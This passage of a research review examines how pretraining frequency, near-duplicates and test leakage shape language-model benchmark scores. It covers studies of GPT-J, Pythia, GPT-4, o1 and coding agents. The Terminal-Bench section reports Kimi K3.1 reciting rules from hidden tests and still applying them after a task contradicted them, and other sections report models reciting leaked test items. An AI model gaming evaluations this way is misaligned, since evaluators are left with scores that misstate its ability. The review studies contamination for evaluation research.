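Michael's view predicts that few-shot accuracy falls as a task or its answers become rarer in the pretraining data. Testing this requires searching the pretraining text, and OpenAI did not release GPT-3's, so the first measurements came from smaller models trained on public text. Their accuracy on arithmetic depended heavily on how common the numbers were in that text. But when researchers compared whole tasks and documents, items that resembled the pretraining text more closely were mostly no easier.

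### Counting numbers in the Pile

The Pile is a public collection of 800 gigabytes of English text from 22 sources. The research group EleutherAI trained several open models on it. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested three of these models, the largest being GPT-J, with 6 billion weights. They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appears in the Pile, and how often two or three terms appear within five words of each other. For "What is 23 times 18?", they could look up the count for 23 alone, for 23 near 18, and for 23 near the answer, 414.

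They wrote 5,000 multiplication questions and 5,000 addition questions, with a first number below 100 and a second between 1 and 50. The model also had to convert units of time, such as hours into minutes. In a harder version of the arithmetic tests, "#" replaced "times" or "plus", so the model had to work out the operation from the examples. Prompts contained up to sixteen worked examples, and the researchers averaged the results over five random sets of examples.

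They then ranked the terms by frequency and calculated

performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

The table shows GPT-J's results with sixteen examples. The ranking uses the frequency of the first number for arithmetic and how often the number appears near the unit for time.

| Task | Overall accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 40.9% | 73 points |
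| Addition | 88.6% | 16 points |
| Multiplication written with "#" | 11.0% | 40 points |
| Addition written with "#" | 26.2% | 39 points |
| Minutes to seconds | 58.4% | 83 points |
| Hours to minutes | 42.8% | 80 points |
| Years to months | 56.7% | 59 points |
| Decades to years | 100.0% | 0 points |

The 73-point gap in multiplication means GPT-J got at least 73% of the questions right for the most frequent numbers and at most 27% for the least frequent ones. Even the rarer numbers in these tests appear millions of times in the Pile. The gap grows to 83 points when questions are ranked by how often the first number appears near the correct answer.

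Brown and colleagues argued that GPT-3 had not simply memorized its sums, because exact phrases such as "23 plus 18" were rare in its training data. Razeghi and colleagues pointed out that searching for exact phrases can miss simpler patterns, since how often a single number appeared in GPT-J's training data alone predicted much of the model's accuracy.

The gap generally widened as the researchers added examples to the prompt, and they took this as a further sign that the model was relying on patterns from pretraining. Some of the widening follows from how the gap is defined. With two examples, GPT-J got only 3.1% of the "#" multiplications right, so the gap could not have exceeded 31 points even if all its correct answers had been in the most frequent tenth. A model that gets everything right has a gap of zero. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model handles rare numbers well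 or that it can hardly do the task.

Converting decades to years is an exception to the pattern. GPT-J's accuracy rose from 76.5% with two examples in the prompt to 99.6% with eight, and the gap fell from 39 points to zero. The model only had to add a zero to the number, and a few examples were apparently enough for it to apply this rule to both common and rare numbers. Razeghi and colleagues thought the task was simple enough for the model to generalise, though they acknowledged that they might have counted the wrong terms.

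### The effect during training

GPT-J came without frequent checkpoints saved during training, so nobody could see when the gap appeared. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released models of eight sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order, with 154 checkpoints of each. They repeated the multiplication test on these checkpoints, counting only the text each model had processed by then. The table shows the performance gap, in percentage points, with four examples in the prompt.

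| Number of weights | After 13,000 updates | After 65,000 updates | After 143,000 updates (end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 billion | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| 2.8 billion | 13 | 34 | 66 |
| 12 billion | 13 | 47 | 76 |

In the smaller models, the gap stayed small throughout training because they rarely got a multiplication right, however common the numbers were. In the larger models, it grew as they learned to multiply. The largest model's gap was already 29 points after 39,000 updates and kept growing until the end of training. These multiplication results look more gradual than the sudden change Biderman and colleagues described after 65,000 updates, about 45% of the way through training.

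They found a similar pattern on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. For each question, they counted the passages that mentioned all the important names in both the question and its answer. The larger models answered more accurately when such passages were more common. This is less surprising than the arithmetic result, because a model has to learn each fact from text, whereas the method for multiplying by 23 also works for 24.

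### Why a correlation with frequency does not show its cause

Numbers that are common in ordinary text also tend to be easy to multiply. Small numbers such as 1 and 2 and round numbers such as 10 and 20 are especially frequent. Multiplying by 1 takes no calculation, and multiplying by 10 only adds a zero. A model that had learned to multiply in the usual way, but made more mistakes on longer calculations, would therefore also be more accurate on frequent numbers. Razeghi and colleagues did not match the numbers for difficulty. They wrote that they made no causal claim and that other factors might explain part of the gap.

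Some of their results are harder to explain by difficulty alone. With two examples, GPT-J's average accuracy was more than 20 points higher when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23, although both numbers have two digits. But 24 is the product of 2, 3 and 4, which may make it easier to work with. The Pythia results don't rule out difficulty as an explanation either, because a network could learn easy multiplications before hard ones even if every number were equally common.

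An experiment that changes the frequencies would be better evidence, and Biderman and colleagues ran one for pronouns. They repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones, then tested how the models matched pronouns to occupations. The change reduced stereotyped choices in all the model sizes they tried, and the model with 6.9 billion weights went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite ones. The frequency of words in the pretraining text can therefore change a model's answers, even late in training. A similar experiment for arithmetic would take pairs of equally hard numbers, such as 37 and 43, and choose at random which of the two to make more common.

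### Likely and unlikely versions of the same task

Instead of changing the pretraining data, researchers can keep the difficulty of a task roughly constant and vary how likely its text is. R. Thomas McCoy, who had led the work on HANS, took this approach in a later project. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that three things would affect a language model's accuracy even when only one answer could be correct:

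1. *The probability of the task.* A model has had more practice at tasks that often appear in its training text.
2. *The probability of the output.* A model favours likely text, so it will do worse when the correct answer is unlikely.
3. *The probability of the input.* A model has had less experience with unusual text, so it may process it less well. They expected this effect to be weaker, because many tasks do not require experience with the particular input.

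The prediction about outputs follows because a model's answer depends on both how well it fits the input and how common it is. In a cipher, only one sentence fits the coded message, so how common that sentence is should not matter. But a model estimates fit imperfectly, so it may still output a wrong sentence that is much more common than the right one.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks: using two kinds of cipher, translating into Pig Latin, forming acronyms, reversing a list of words, moving misplaced articles, counting, sorting, multiplying, applying a linear function and giving the birthdays of public figures. They asked the models to answer directly, without step-by-step reasoning.

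For several tasks, they needed sentences of different probabilities. The likely ones came from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" To make less likely ones, they used a language model to replace some words with improbable words of the same length, giving "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of these sentences to make the least likely set.

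The main cipher was rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. People use it in online forums to hide spoilers. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| What varied | Task | Accuracy, likely version | Accuracy, unlikely version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Pig Latin, common or rare rules | 42% | 23% |
| Output | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
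| Input | Encoding into rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

The mistakes often looked like ordinary text. For example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13. When McCoy and colleagues encoded the same sentence with a shift of 12, GPT-4 gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This answer is fluent and starts with the right letter, but it has little to do with the message.

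Other tests made small changes to familiar rules. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When it had to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The models also had to form acronyms from the second letter of each word and sort lists into reverse alphabetical order.

These comparisons control for difficulty much better than a ranking of numbers by frequency, but not perfectly. The alphabet has 26 letters, so shifting a letter 13 places forwards or backwards gives the same result. A model that confuses the two directions will still decode rot-13 correctly, but it will fail with a shift of 12 or 2. Some of the advantage of rot-13 may therefore be unrelated to how often it appears online.

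The results for output probability avoid this problem, because the cipher stayed the same and only the sentence changed. Decoding every letter separately would give equal accuracy on likely and unlikely sentences, but GPT-4 did better on the likely ones, as someone guessing words from context would. In a separate test, GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of a list of words correctly, so it did not lack information about the letters in a word.

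McCoy and colleagues said that these tasks are harder for language models but not impossible. They chose tasks on which they expected errors, and they knew that step-by-step prompting could raise accuracy. Their percentages therefore show how much probability mattered in deliberately unusual cases, not its effect on an average benchmark.

### The effect in a reasoning model

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early test of whether training a model to reason would remove these effects. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps before answering. Decoding a cipher and reversing a list both have exact procedures, so a model that follows them should be accurate whatever the words are.

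In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview. It did much better than earlier models overall, but its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable ones. That gap is 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4, although o1-preview was much more accurate on both the least and most probable sentences. It was also more accurate when the correct output was likely in tests of translating from Pig Latin, moving articles and reversing lists.

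Task rarity had a weaker effect. On the original tests, o1-preview scored about the same on common and rare versions of a task, but many of its scores were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list started with "i", the model was substantially better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the sentences were less probable, it was better at decoding text shifted by 13 letters than by 12.

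OpenAI hid the model's reasoning but reported how many tokens it used, which gives a second measure of difficulty. The model scored 100% on acronyms made from first letters and 99.9% on those made from second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, a difference that accuracy alone would not show. It also tended to use more tokens when the correct output was improbable.

McCoy and colleagues suggested two explanations. The model may make more mistakes when it writes improbable text in its reasoning, or it may be more likely to produce reasoning that leads to a plausible answer. They could not distinguish between the two because the reasoning was hidden. A model that ran a program to decode the message could avoid both problems.

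### Similar text and frequent terms

Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, tested whether tasks similar to the pretraining text are easier than dissimilar ones. They mostly found no such relation, although Michael's view might seem to imply one.

They began with a case where similarity should matter. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights had to decide whether a post came from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. The Pile is mostly English, and the model did best on the original English posts. Its accuracy gradually fell as the researchers translated more of each post into another language, which made the text less similar to the Pile but kept the task the same.

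They then compared different tasks, using multiple-choice questions from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection. They tested three models, each trained on either the Pile or C4, another public collection. Their six measures of similarity included how closely the frequencies of word pairs matched, how close the texts were in meaning (as measured by another language model), and how well the tested model predicted the questions. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no statistically significant correlation between any of the measures and accuracy.

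This is weaker evidence of no relation than it may seem, because the reported p-values imply about sixteen tasks, and with so few, only a correlation stronger than roughly 0.7 could have passed the corrected threshold. The strongest correlations, 0.67 without examples and 0.64 with two, came close. Both were for Flan-T5 XL, the most accurate of the three models, which scored higher on tasks whose word pairs better matched the pretraining text. Yauney and colleagues said they had not ruled out that similarity matters, and that it might matter more in models with over 7 billion weights.

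Differences in difficulty could also hide a real effect. Suppose differences in similarity typically change a task's accuracy by 5 points, while all other differences between tasks change it by 20. The correlation between similarity and accuracy would then be only 5/√(5² + 20²) ≈ 0.24, which a test on sixteen tasks would rarely detect.

The researchers also compared items within each task, which gives more convincing evidence because it reduces this problem. For each item, they found the most similar document in the pretraining data. The items that the models answered correctly were not consistently more similar to their closest document than the items that the models got wrong.

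This is compatible with the arithmetic results, because similarity to the closest document does not measure how often a term appears. "What is 23 times 18?" and "What is 24 times 18?" are almost identical as text, so both probably have equally close matches in the Pile, but 24 can still appear there much more often than 23. A measure based on the closest match will miss this difference, and so will a measure of overall meaning if it represents most numbers similarly.

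An item can also closely resemble the pretraining text without that text helping the model answer it. Yauney and colleagues asked the model whether forum posts like those in their first experiment had appeared before or after noon. The posts were about as similar to the Pile as before, but the model did no better than guessing. A post about bicycles contains many clues to its subject but hardly any to the time of day.

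The measures of similarity did not even correlate significantly with one another, so "similar to the pretraining data" has no single meaning. A researcher who uses it to explain a high score needs to specify what was similar. Michael's argument depends only on the narrower claim that ordinary text contains regularities that lead to the right answer. Neither number frequency nor document similarity measures those regularities directly.

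### Choosing the pretraining text by its words

In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of word frequencies by training models from scratch on different text, keeping the training method the same. They cited *Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026) as having found that accuracy correlates with how common the words in a test item are. But existing models that differ in pretraining text also differ in size and training method, which makes the effect of the text hard to isolate.

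They measured how well a collection of text matches a benchmark by comparing the frequencies of single words:

UCE = −Σ *Q*(*w*) log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*w*)

Here *Q*(*w*) is the word *w*'s share of the benchmark's words, *P*(*w*) is its share of the pretraining text, and UCE stands for unigram cross-entropy. A lower UCE means a better match between the benchmark and the pretraining text. A word that makes up 1% of a benchmark adds about 0.10 bits to the total if it is one word in 1,000 in the pretraining text, and about 0.13 bits if it is one in 8,000.

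The researchers trained models with up to 3.4 billion weights on four collections of web text. On each of the ten benchmarks, models did better when the words of their pretraining text matched the benchmark more closely. The best collection depended on the benchmark. FineWeb-Edu had the closest match and the highest accuracy on science questions such as ARC, while C4 led on HellaSwag. Differences in subject matter could explain this reversal, since a collection with more school science would contain both the words and the facts that ARC requires. General differences in quality would not explain it.

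Next, they selected documents from within one collection. They pooled the words of seven benchmarks, ranked the documents by how much each improved the match, and kept the top 20%. They trained new models on equal amounts of selected and randomly chosen text. The table shows the results for FineWeb-Edu, averaged over three training runs.

| Number of weights | Test | Random text | Selected text |
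|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | Seven target benchmarks | 59.1% | 61.9% |
| 1.3 billion | Four other benchmarks | 42.6% | 43.4% |
| 3.3 billion | Seven target benchmarks | 62.8% | 64.6% |
| 3.3 billion | Four other benchmarks | 44.9% | 45.6% |

Selecting text from another collection, DCLM, raised the smaller model's accuracy on the target benchmarks by about 4 points. Most of this gain remained after the researchers removed documents that shared long phrases with the benchmarks and retrained the model, so leaked test items were not the main cause. The models trained on selected text also had the highest average scores with five examples in the prompt.

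This shows that matching the pretraining text to a benchmark raises accuracy on that benchmark, but it does not isolate the effect of the wording. A document that uses the vocabulary of school science is probably about school science, so the selection also changed the facts, topics and styles the model learned. To separate these effects, Kim and colleagues suggested testing paraphrases, which would keep a question's meaning but change its words. They also regarded the gains as an upper limit for the effect of matching, because they had used the benchmarks to choose the text.

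Word matching failed to predict which collection would do best on tests of grammar, mathematics word problems or languages other than English. The failure on mathematics does not conflict with the arithmetic results, because the two studies measured different things. A collection's overall vocabulary is a poor guide to how often it contains a particular number, and an even poorer guide to how often it shows a correct calculation.

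### Hidden constraints in models from 2026

In these studies, researchers have searched or controlled pretraining data only for models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They cannot count how often an association occurs in the training text of newer models, but they can test whether a familiar association still leads those models to wrong answers.

A question of this kind spread online in February 2026. It asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time. The distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of unstated requirement a hidden constraint.

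They first measured how seven open models' preference for walking changed as the car wash moved from 10 metres to 100 kilometres away. A model that accounted for the constraint should prefer driving at every distance. Instead, all seven followed much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, with the whole curve shifted towards driving. Six preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving at every distance, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

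A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a model has used the constraint. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the right answer, such as changing the object someone has to transport from a couch to a lamp. A model that always prefers the same action gets one question in each pair wrong, so the pairs work much like the balanced test set that exposed BERT's shortcuts on arguments. The table shows how often some of the ten models chose the action the constraint requires.

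| | Constraint applies (higher is better) | Constraint removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Nine of the ten models were worse than the human raters at distinguishing the two versions, though the raters' figures are probably a little too favourable because they also helped select the questions. Questions like the original one, in which an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. When that constraint applied, the models chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of constraint. Telling four of the models to think step by step made almost no difference.

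Michael predicted errors like the car-wash one because short distances and walking go together in ordinary text, and a trip to a car wash is an unusual exception. But Li and colleagues did not measure how common any of these associations are in pretraining data. Models also made the opposite mistake more often, following a constraint that was no longer there. That mistake might come from ordinary text, from later training that favours cautious answers, or from practice on similar puzzles. The study shows that the models of 2026 can still give right answers for the wrong reason, but it does not show how they learned to do so.

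### The share of accuracy that frequency explains

None of these studies measures what share of a current model's correct answers depends on frequency in the pretraining data, and a performance gap doesn't directly give that share. The GPT-J results allow a rough estimate for an older model. If frequency alone caused the gap in multiplication accuracy between common and rare numbers, making every number as rare as those in the least frequent tenth would lower GPT-J's accuracy from 41% to at most 27%. At least a third of its correct answers would then depend on frequency. The same calculation gives at least 6% for addition. The true shares could be much lower if common numbers are also easier, and the two estimates differ too much for either to be a safe guess for other tasks.

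Kim and colleagues' experiment comes closer to measuring a cause, but the gains were only about 2 to 4 points on scores of around 60%. The experiment compared well-matched text with ordinary web text, so the gains leave out whatever the ordinary text already contributed. The models had no instruction tuning or training on human feedback, and Kim and colleagues said that whether the effect survives such training remains to be tested. Outside researchers also can't count the terms in the leading commercial models' pretraining data, because developers keep that data private.

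The results also don't show that this dependence is peculiar to few-shot prompting. A fine-tuned model starts from the same pretrained weights, and could also do better on common numbers and likely sentences. Yauney and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the tasks in GLUE and found that its accuracy on an item was unrelated to the item's similarity to either the pretraining text or the fine-tuning examples. But they did not measure term frequency. None of these studies measured the frequency gap in the same model under both few-shot prompting and fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning on thousands of examples would close it.

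## What do the scores predict about new tasks?

People mostly care about a benchmark score as evidence of how well a model will do on other work. Suppose a model scores 85% on a benchmark, and someone then gives it a new task that people find equally hard. The three views imply different levels of performance on the new task, and results on such tasks could prove any of them wrong.

If Finnveden is right, a model that scores 85% on a benchmark after seeing only a few examples, and does about as well on dozens of other benchmarks, should score close to 85% on a new task. If a model reached 85% through fine-tuning, its score should drop more. The argument would fail if, across a wide sample of new tasks, few-shot models' scores dropped as much as those of fine-tuned models with the same starting score. One bad result would not refute the argument, because Finnveden expected benchmarks to be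 only a rough sample of useful tasks.

If Michael is right, a model's score on a new task depends on whether ordinary text contains regularities that lead to the right answers. He would be wrong if models did as well on tasks that people rarely write about as on common ones of equal difficulty. The altered-rule tests support his view so far, since GPT-4 handled common rules for Pig Latin better than rare ones.

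Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would expect a score of 85% to mean different things for different models, depending on how much each had been trained on similar items. If researchers fine-tuned every model on the benchmark's task, and later on the new task, the models should rank in roughly the same order on both. A large change in the order would count against this view, and so would prompted scores that predicted the order on the new task as well as the fine-tuned scores did.

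All these tests need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models, such as the accuracy of people who attempt both tasks. Without one, a lower score on the new task could just mean that the task was harder.

### Finnveden's forecasts for PaLM and GPT-4

Finnveden's two follow-ups checked his extrapolations against models built later. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), he added the few-shot scores of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to his graph of GPT-3's scores. He fitted the trend lines only to GPT-3's scores, so PaLM's scores could test them.

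PaLM's average score was right on the trend. It was above trend on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and below it on factual questions, pronoun puzzles and filling in missing text. Finnveden put little weight on the average because he had counted every group of benchmarks equally, even though some were much more robust than others. He had also expected training methods to improve in the two years after GPT-3, in which case PaLM should have beaten a forecast based on size and data alone.

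GPT-4 gave a similar result in 2023. OpenAI had published its scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks in the original forecast. GPT-4 was above trend on ARC, below it on WinoGrande (pronouns) and DROP (reading with some arithmetic), and on trend on HellaSwag. Its average was again on the trend line, which Finnveden had by then refitted to include PaLM. He used an outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute to place it on the graph.

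These forecasts deserve some credit because PaLM's average fell on the same line as GPT-3's few-shot scores, even though Google trained PaLM on different text. That would be unlikely if GPT-3's scores had been accidents of one model's training.

A forecast of scores on the same benchmarks can be accurate whatever produces those scores. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 4 points through general skill and another 4 because the model gets better at detecting clumsy wrong answers. The benchmark score rises by 8 points each time, so a forecaster who extends the line predicts it correctly. On a new task where all the wrong answers sound natural, the score rises by only 4 points per tenfold increase. The forecaster could not learn this from the benchmark scores.

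Neither follow-up included a new kind of task or a fine-tuned model, so neither could test Finnveden's claim that few-shot scores carry over better. Finnveden thought newer and harder benchmarks, such as MMLU, would be more informative than ones that models had nearly solved.

### Near-duplicates in the training data

A test item is new to a model only if no version of it was in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for reworded test items in the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish that data.

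They call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. The training item may reword the test task, state a more general task that includes it, or supply the key idea. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, requires a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does this with different code and variable names. An exact duplicate repeats the test item word for word apart from formatting.

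The researchers searched all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. A program found the training items closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one near-duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Developers usually filter training data by looking for long runs of shared text, but no single standard method removed more than 6.5% of the near-duplicates.

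The definition behind these figures is broad. Flattening a list is a standard exercise that probably appears many times in any large collection of code, and a programmer who learned it from a textbook would not have cheated on MBPP. The 100% figure may therefore reflect how common MBPP's tasks are, as Michael would have expected, more than any mistake in preparing the data.

To find out how near-duplicates affect scores, the researchers split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or near-duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both. They also tested it on a related benchmark for each. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the worked solutions for training. The table covers MBPP and MuSR; MuSR is a set of stories that require several steps of reasoning. "Seen" items are those whose copies or near-duplicates were in the fine-tuning data.

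| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, seen | MuSR, unseen | TrueDetective (related) | MBPP, seen | MBPP, unseen | HumanEval (related) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% | 28% | – | 46% | 55% |
| Exact copies | 88% | 87% | 28% | 63% | 49% | 49% |
| Near-duplicates | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28–30% | 55% | 54% | 67% |
| Similar text, not duplicates | – | 65–69% | 25–27% | – | 49% | 53% |

Olmo 3's accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR. It had never seen the items in the second half, so it must have learned something about MuSR problems in general. Training on text about similar subjects that did not duplicate any item made little difference. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, stayed flat, so the researchers call the effect shallow generalisation, meaning a gain that extends to a benchmark's other items but not to related benchmarks.

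The evidence that the generalisation is shallow is weaker than the evidence that it occurs. Before fine-tuning, Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing scores about 24%. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may be too hard for a model of this size, in which case a real improvement in reasoning might not have raised the score.

By contrast, near-duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy on HumanEval, another set of short programming problems, by 12 points, more than they raised accuracy on MBPP itself. These figures are imprecise, since each HumanEval score has a standard error of nearly 4 points, but this was the only case in the experiment where the related benchmark was both similar to the target and easy enough to show a gain. The result suggests that the model had learned something useful about writing short functions.

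The third benchmark, ZebraLogic, is a set of logic puzzles. Training on exact copies raised accuracy from 37% to 48% on seen puzzles and 43% on unseen ones, but near-duplicates hardly helped, and one heavily altered version lowered accuracy on both halves to 28%. The split between seen and unseen puzzles was not clean, because Olmo 3's developers had accidentally included about half of the ZebraLogic test set in its earlier training. They have since corrected the error.

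### A realistic number of near-duplicates

Fine-tuning only on copies of a benchmark exaggerates the duplication that happens by accident, so Spiesberger and colleagues tried to match the natural rate in another experiment. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches to an MBPP item were real duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001).

They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples each, in three versions:

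- **Clean:** ordinary instruction data with no MuSR items.
- **Near-duplicate:** the same data with 500 examples replaced by near-duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR items.
- **Exact:** the same data with 500 examples replaced by exact copies of those 125 items, four of each.

The next table shows how many points higher than the clean model each version scored after ten passes through the data.

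| Model | Near-duplicates, seen items | Near-duplicates, unseen items | Exact copies, unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 | 11.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 11.4 | 11.7 |

The gain on unseen items was between two thirds and three quarters as large as the gain on seen items. Deleting the 125 seen items from the test would therefore have left most of the inflation in the score.

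The Olmo result is the least certain. After five passes, the clean and near-duplicate versions did equally well on unseen items, and part of the later gap arose because the clean version fell from 57% to 51%. The two Qwen models showed a clear gap by the fifth pass.

The researchers measured the "natural rate" on MBPP but applied it to MuSR, which had no near-duplicates in the data they searched. Stories written for a reasoning test are much rarer online than short Python exercises. The experiment shows what would happen to MuSR scores if its items were as common as MBPP's, and many benchmarks probably fall between the two.

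### Base models that recite the test

Researchers usually stop a few-shot model as soon as it has answered the question. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, let four base models keep writing. Given several solved examples and a question, a base model tends to continue with more questions of the same kind. Some of the questions the four models wrote were other items from the same test set that were not in the prompt.

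Qin and colleagues call this kind of contamination "benchleaking", and they use "benchmaxxing" for tuning a model to a benchmark without using its test items. They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer. For programming problems, correct code counted only if it matched the reference solution. One recited problem preserved the original's misspelling "examble".

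They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | OpenBookQA items leaked | GSM8K items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
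| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

Baidu's ERNIE model dropped from first place to last. The recitations are strong evidence of leaks, because a model has almost no chance of inventing a whole question, its options and its answer word for word. The exception is WinoGrande, where all four models matched 13–14% of the items. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can write the other. Qin and colleagues did not treat those matches as leaks.

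The adjusted average can understate a model's ability because it gives no credit for a leaked item, even if the model could have solved it without having seen it. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval from memory, so its adjusted score there could not exceed 3.7%, however good it was at programming.

A fairer comparison uses only the items that the model did not recite, and accuracy on those items can be roughly calculated from the published figures. On OpenBookQA, these items made up 14.6% of the test, and the ones ERNIE answered correctly made up 14.2%. Its accuracy on them was therefore about 97%, compared with 98.6% on the whole test. On GSM8K, the same calculation gives 86% on the unrecited items, compared with 91% overall.

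So ERNIE did nearly as well on items it had not recited. It might have solved most of the leaked ones anyway. The other items may also have leaked without the model reciting them, or training on the leaked ones may have raised its accuracy on the rest, as near-duplicates did for MuSR. Only newly written items could separate these explanations. The 16.6-point fall in ERNIE's average is therefore a generous estimate of how much it gained by reciting items.

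These scores came from few-shot tests of models without instruction tuning, a setting in which Brown and colleagues thought overly narrow learning was less likely. For ERNIE on these benchmarks, the number of examples in the prompt is almost no guide to how many the model had been trained on.

### Small changes to familiar coding tasks

Leading developers now report many of their results for coding agents, which are models that read, run and edit code over many steps. DeepSWE, one of the newer tests of these agents, has 113 tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, says the tasks were written from scratch and never added to the public projects they concern. This makes it less likely that the solutions were in a model's training data.

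MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026, takes 89 DeepSWE tasks and changes either what they require or the code the agent starts from. The reference solutions and tests change to match. A modified task might, for example, require lowercase filenames. Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions with the same software:

| Model | Original DeepSWE tasks | Modified MaxxBench tasks | Fall |
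|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The models attempted each original task four times and each modified task only twice, so each modified score is based on at most 178 attempts. If all the attempts were independent, each fall in score would have a standard error of about 4 points. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the estimates less certain, although using the same 89 tasks in both versions reduces the uncertainty. The falls are probably real, but the estimates are too imprecise to put much weight on their exact sizes or on the small difference between the two models.

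Qin and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to specific benchmarks. The comparison is consistent with that, but it doesn't measure how hard the modified tasks are, and an added requirement gives a model another way to fail. If experienced programmers also scored 10 points lower on the modified tasks, difficulty would explain most of the fall. Testing a model trained before DeepSWE existed would be a useful check, because any fall in its score could not come from tuning to DeepSWE.

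The evidence of leaks is more direct on Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line and hidden tests grade the result. In a November 2026 report that has not been peer reviewed, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were instructions in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept applying the old rule.

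Qin and colleagues repeated part of this work, with one attempt per task. While solving tasks normally, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated possible hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for Kimi K3. When they prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 and 6 of 66 tasks, respectively. On a task to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale, the model listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, though the task didn't specify any ranges.

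An automatic judge counted these cases, and some could be good guesses. For example, music textbooks give conventional ranges for each voice. Guessing is a much weaker explanation when a model keeps following a rule that the task now contradicts.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from public Python projects. An agent receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after engineers screened the problems, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

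OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a function name that was not in the problem description. Others checked for features that the description left out.

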